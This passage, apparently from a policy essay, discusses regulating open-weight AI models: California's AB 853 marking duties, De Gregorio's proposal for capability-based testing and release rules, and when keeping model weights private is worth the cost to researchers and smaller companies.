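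Marking duties are more contentious. Consumer Reports supported AB 853, while the Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)*. De Gregorio thinks marking duties belong with applications, because users can often remove the marking mechanism from a model. Placing the duties there would spare hobbyists and researchers who share weights, but it would not reduce downloads of models without a marking mechanism, as AB 853 is meant to do.

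De Gregorio proposes testing and release rules that limit specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models. A developer would face restrictions if tests showed, for instance, that its model could consistently write working attacks on critical software flaws. Developers who tested carefully and published the results could get some protection from liability. Most open-weight models would presumably pass, and their developers would bear only the cost of the tests, which a government could cover for small developers.

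This answer is weakest for the few models that fail the test. De Gregorio suggests releasing most of such a model and controlling access to the dangerous part, but he admits that this is technically challenging, and no current safeguard reliably survives a determined attempt to remove it. A government that took the test seriously would therefore have to ask the developer to keep the weights private. Researchers would lose access to the kind of model they most need to study, and smaller companies could not build on it. Commey's model suggests that keeping the weights private can be worth these losses when casual misuse would be severe. If an equally capable model is already available elsewhere, the advocates have the better argument.
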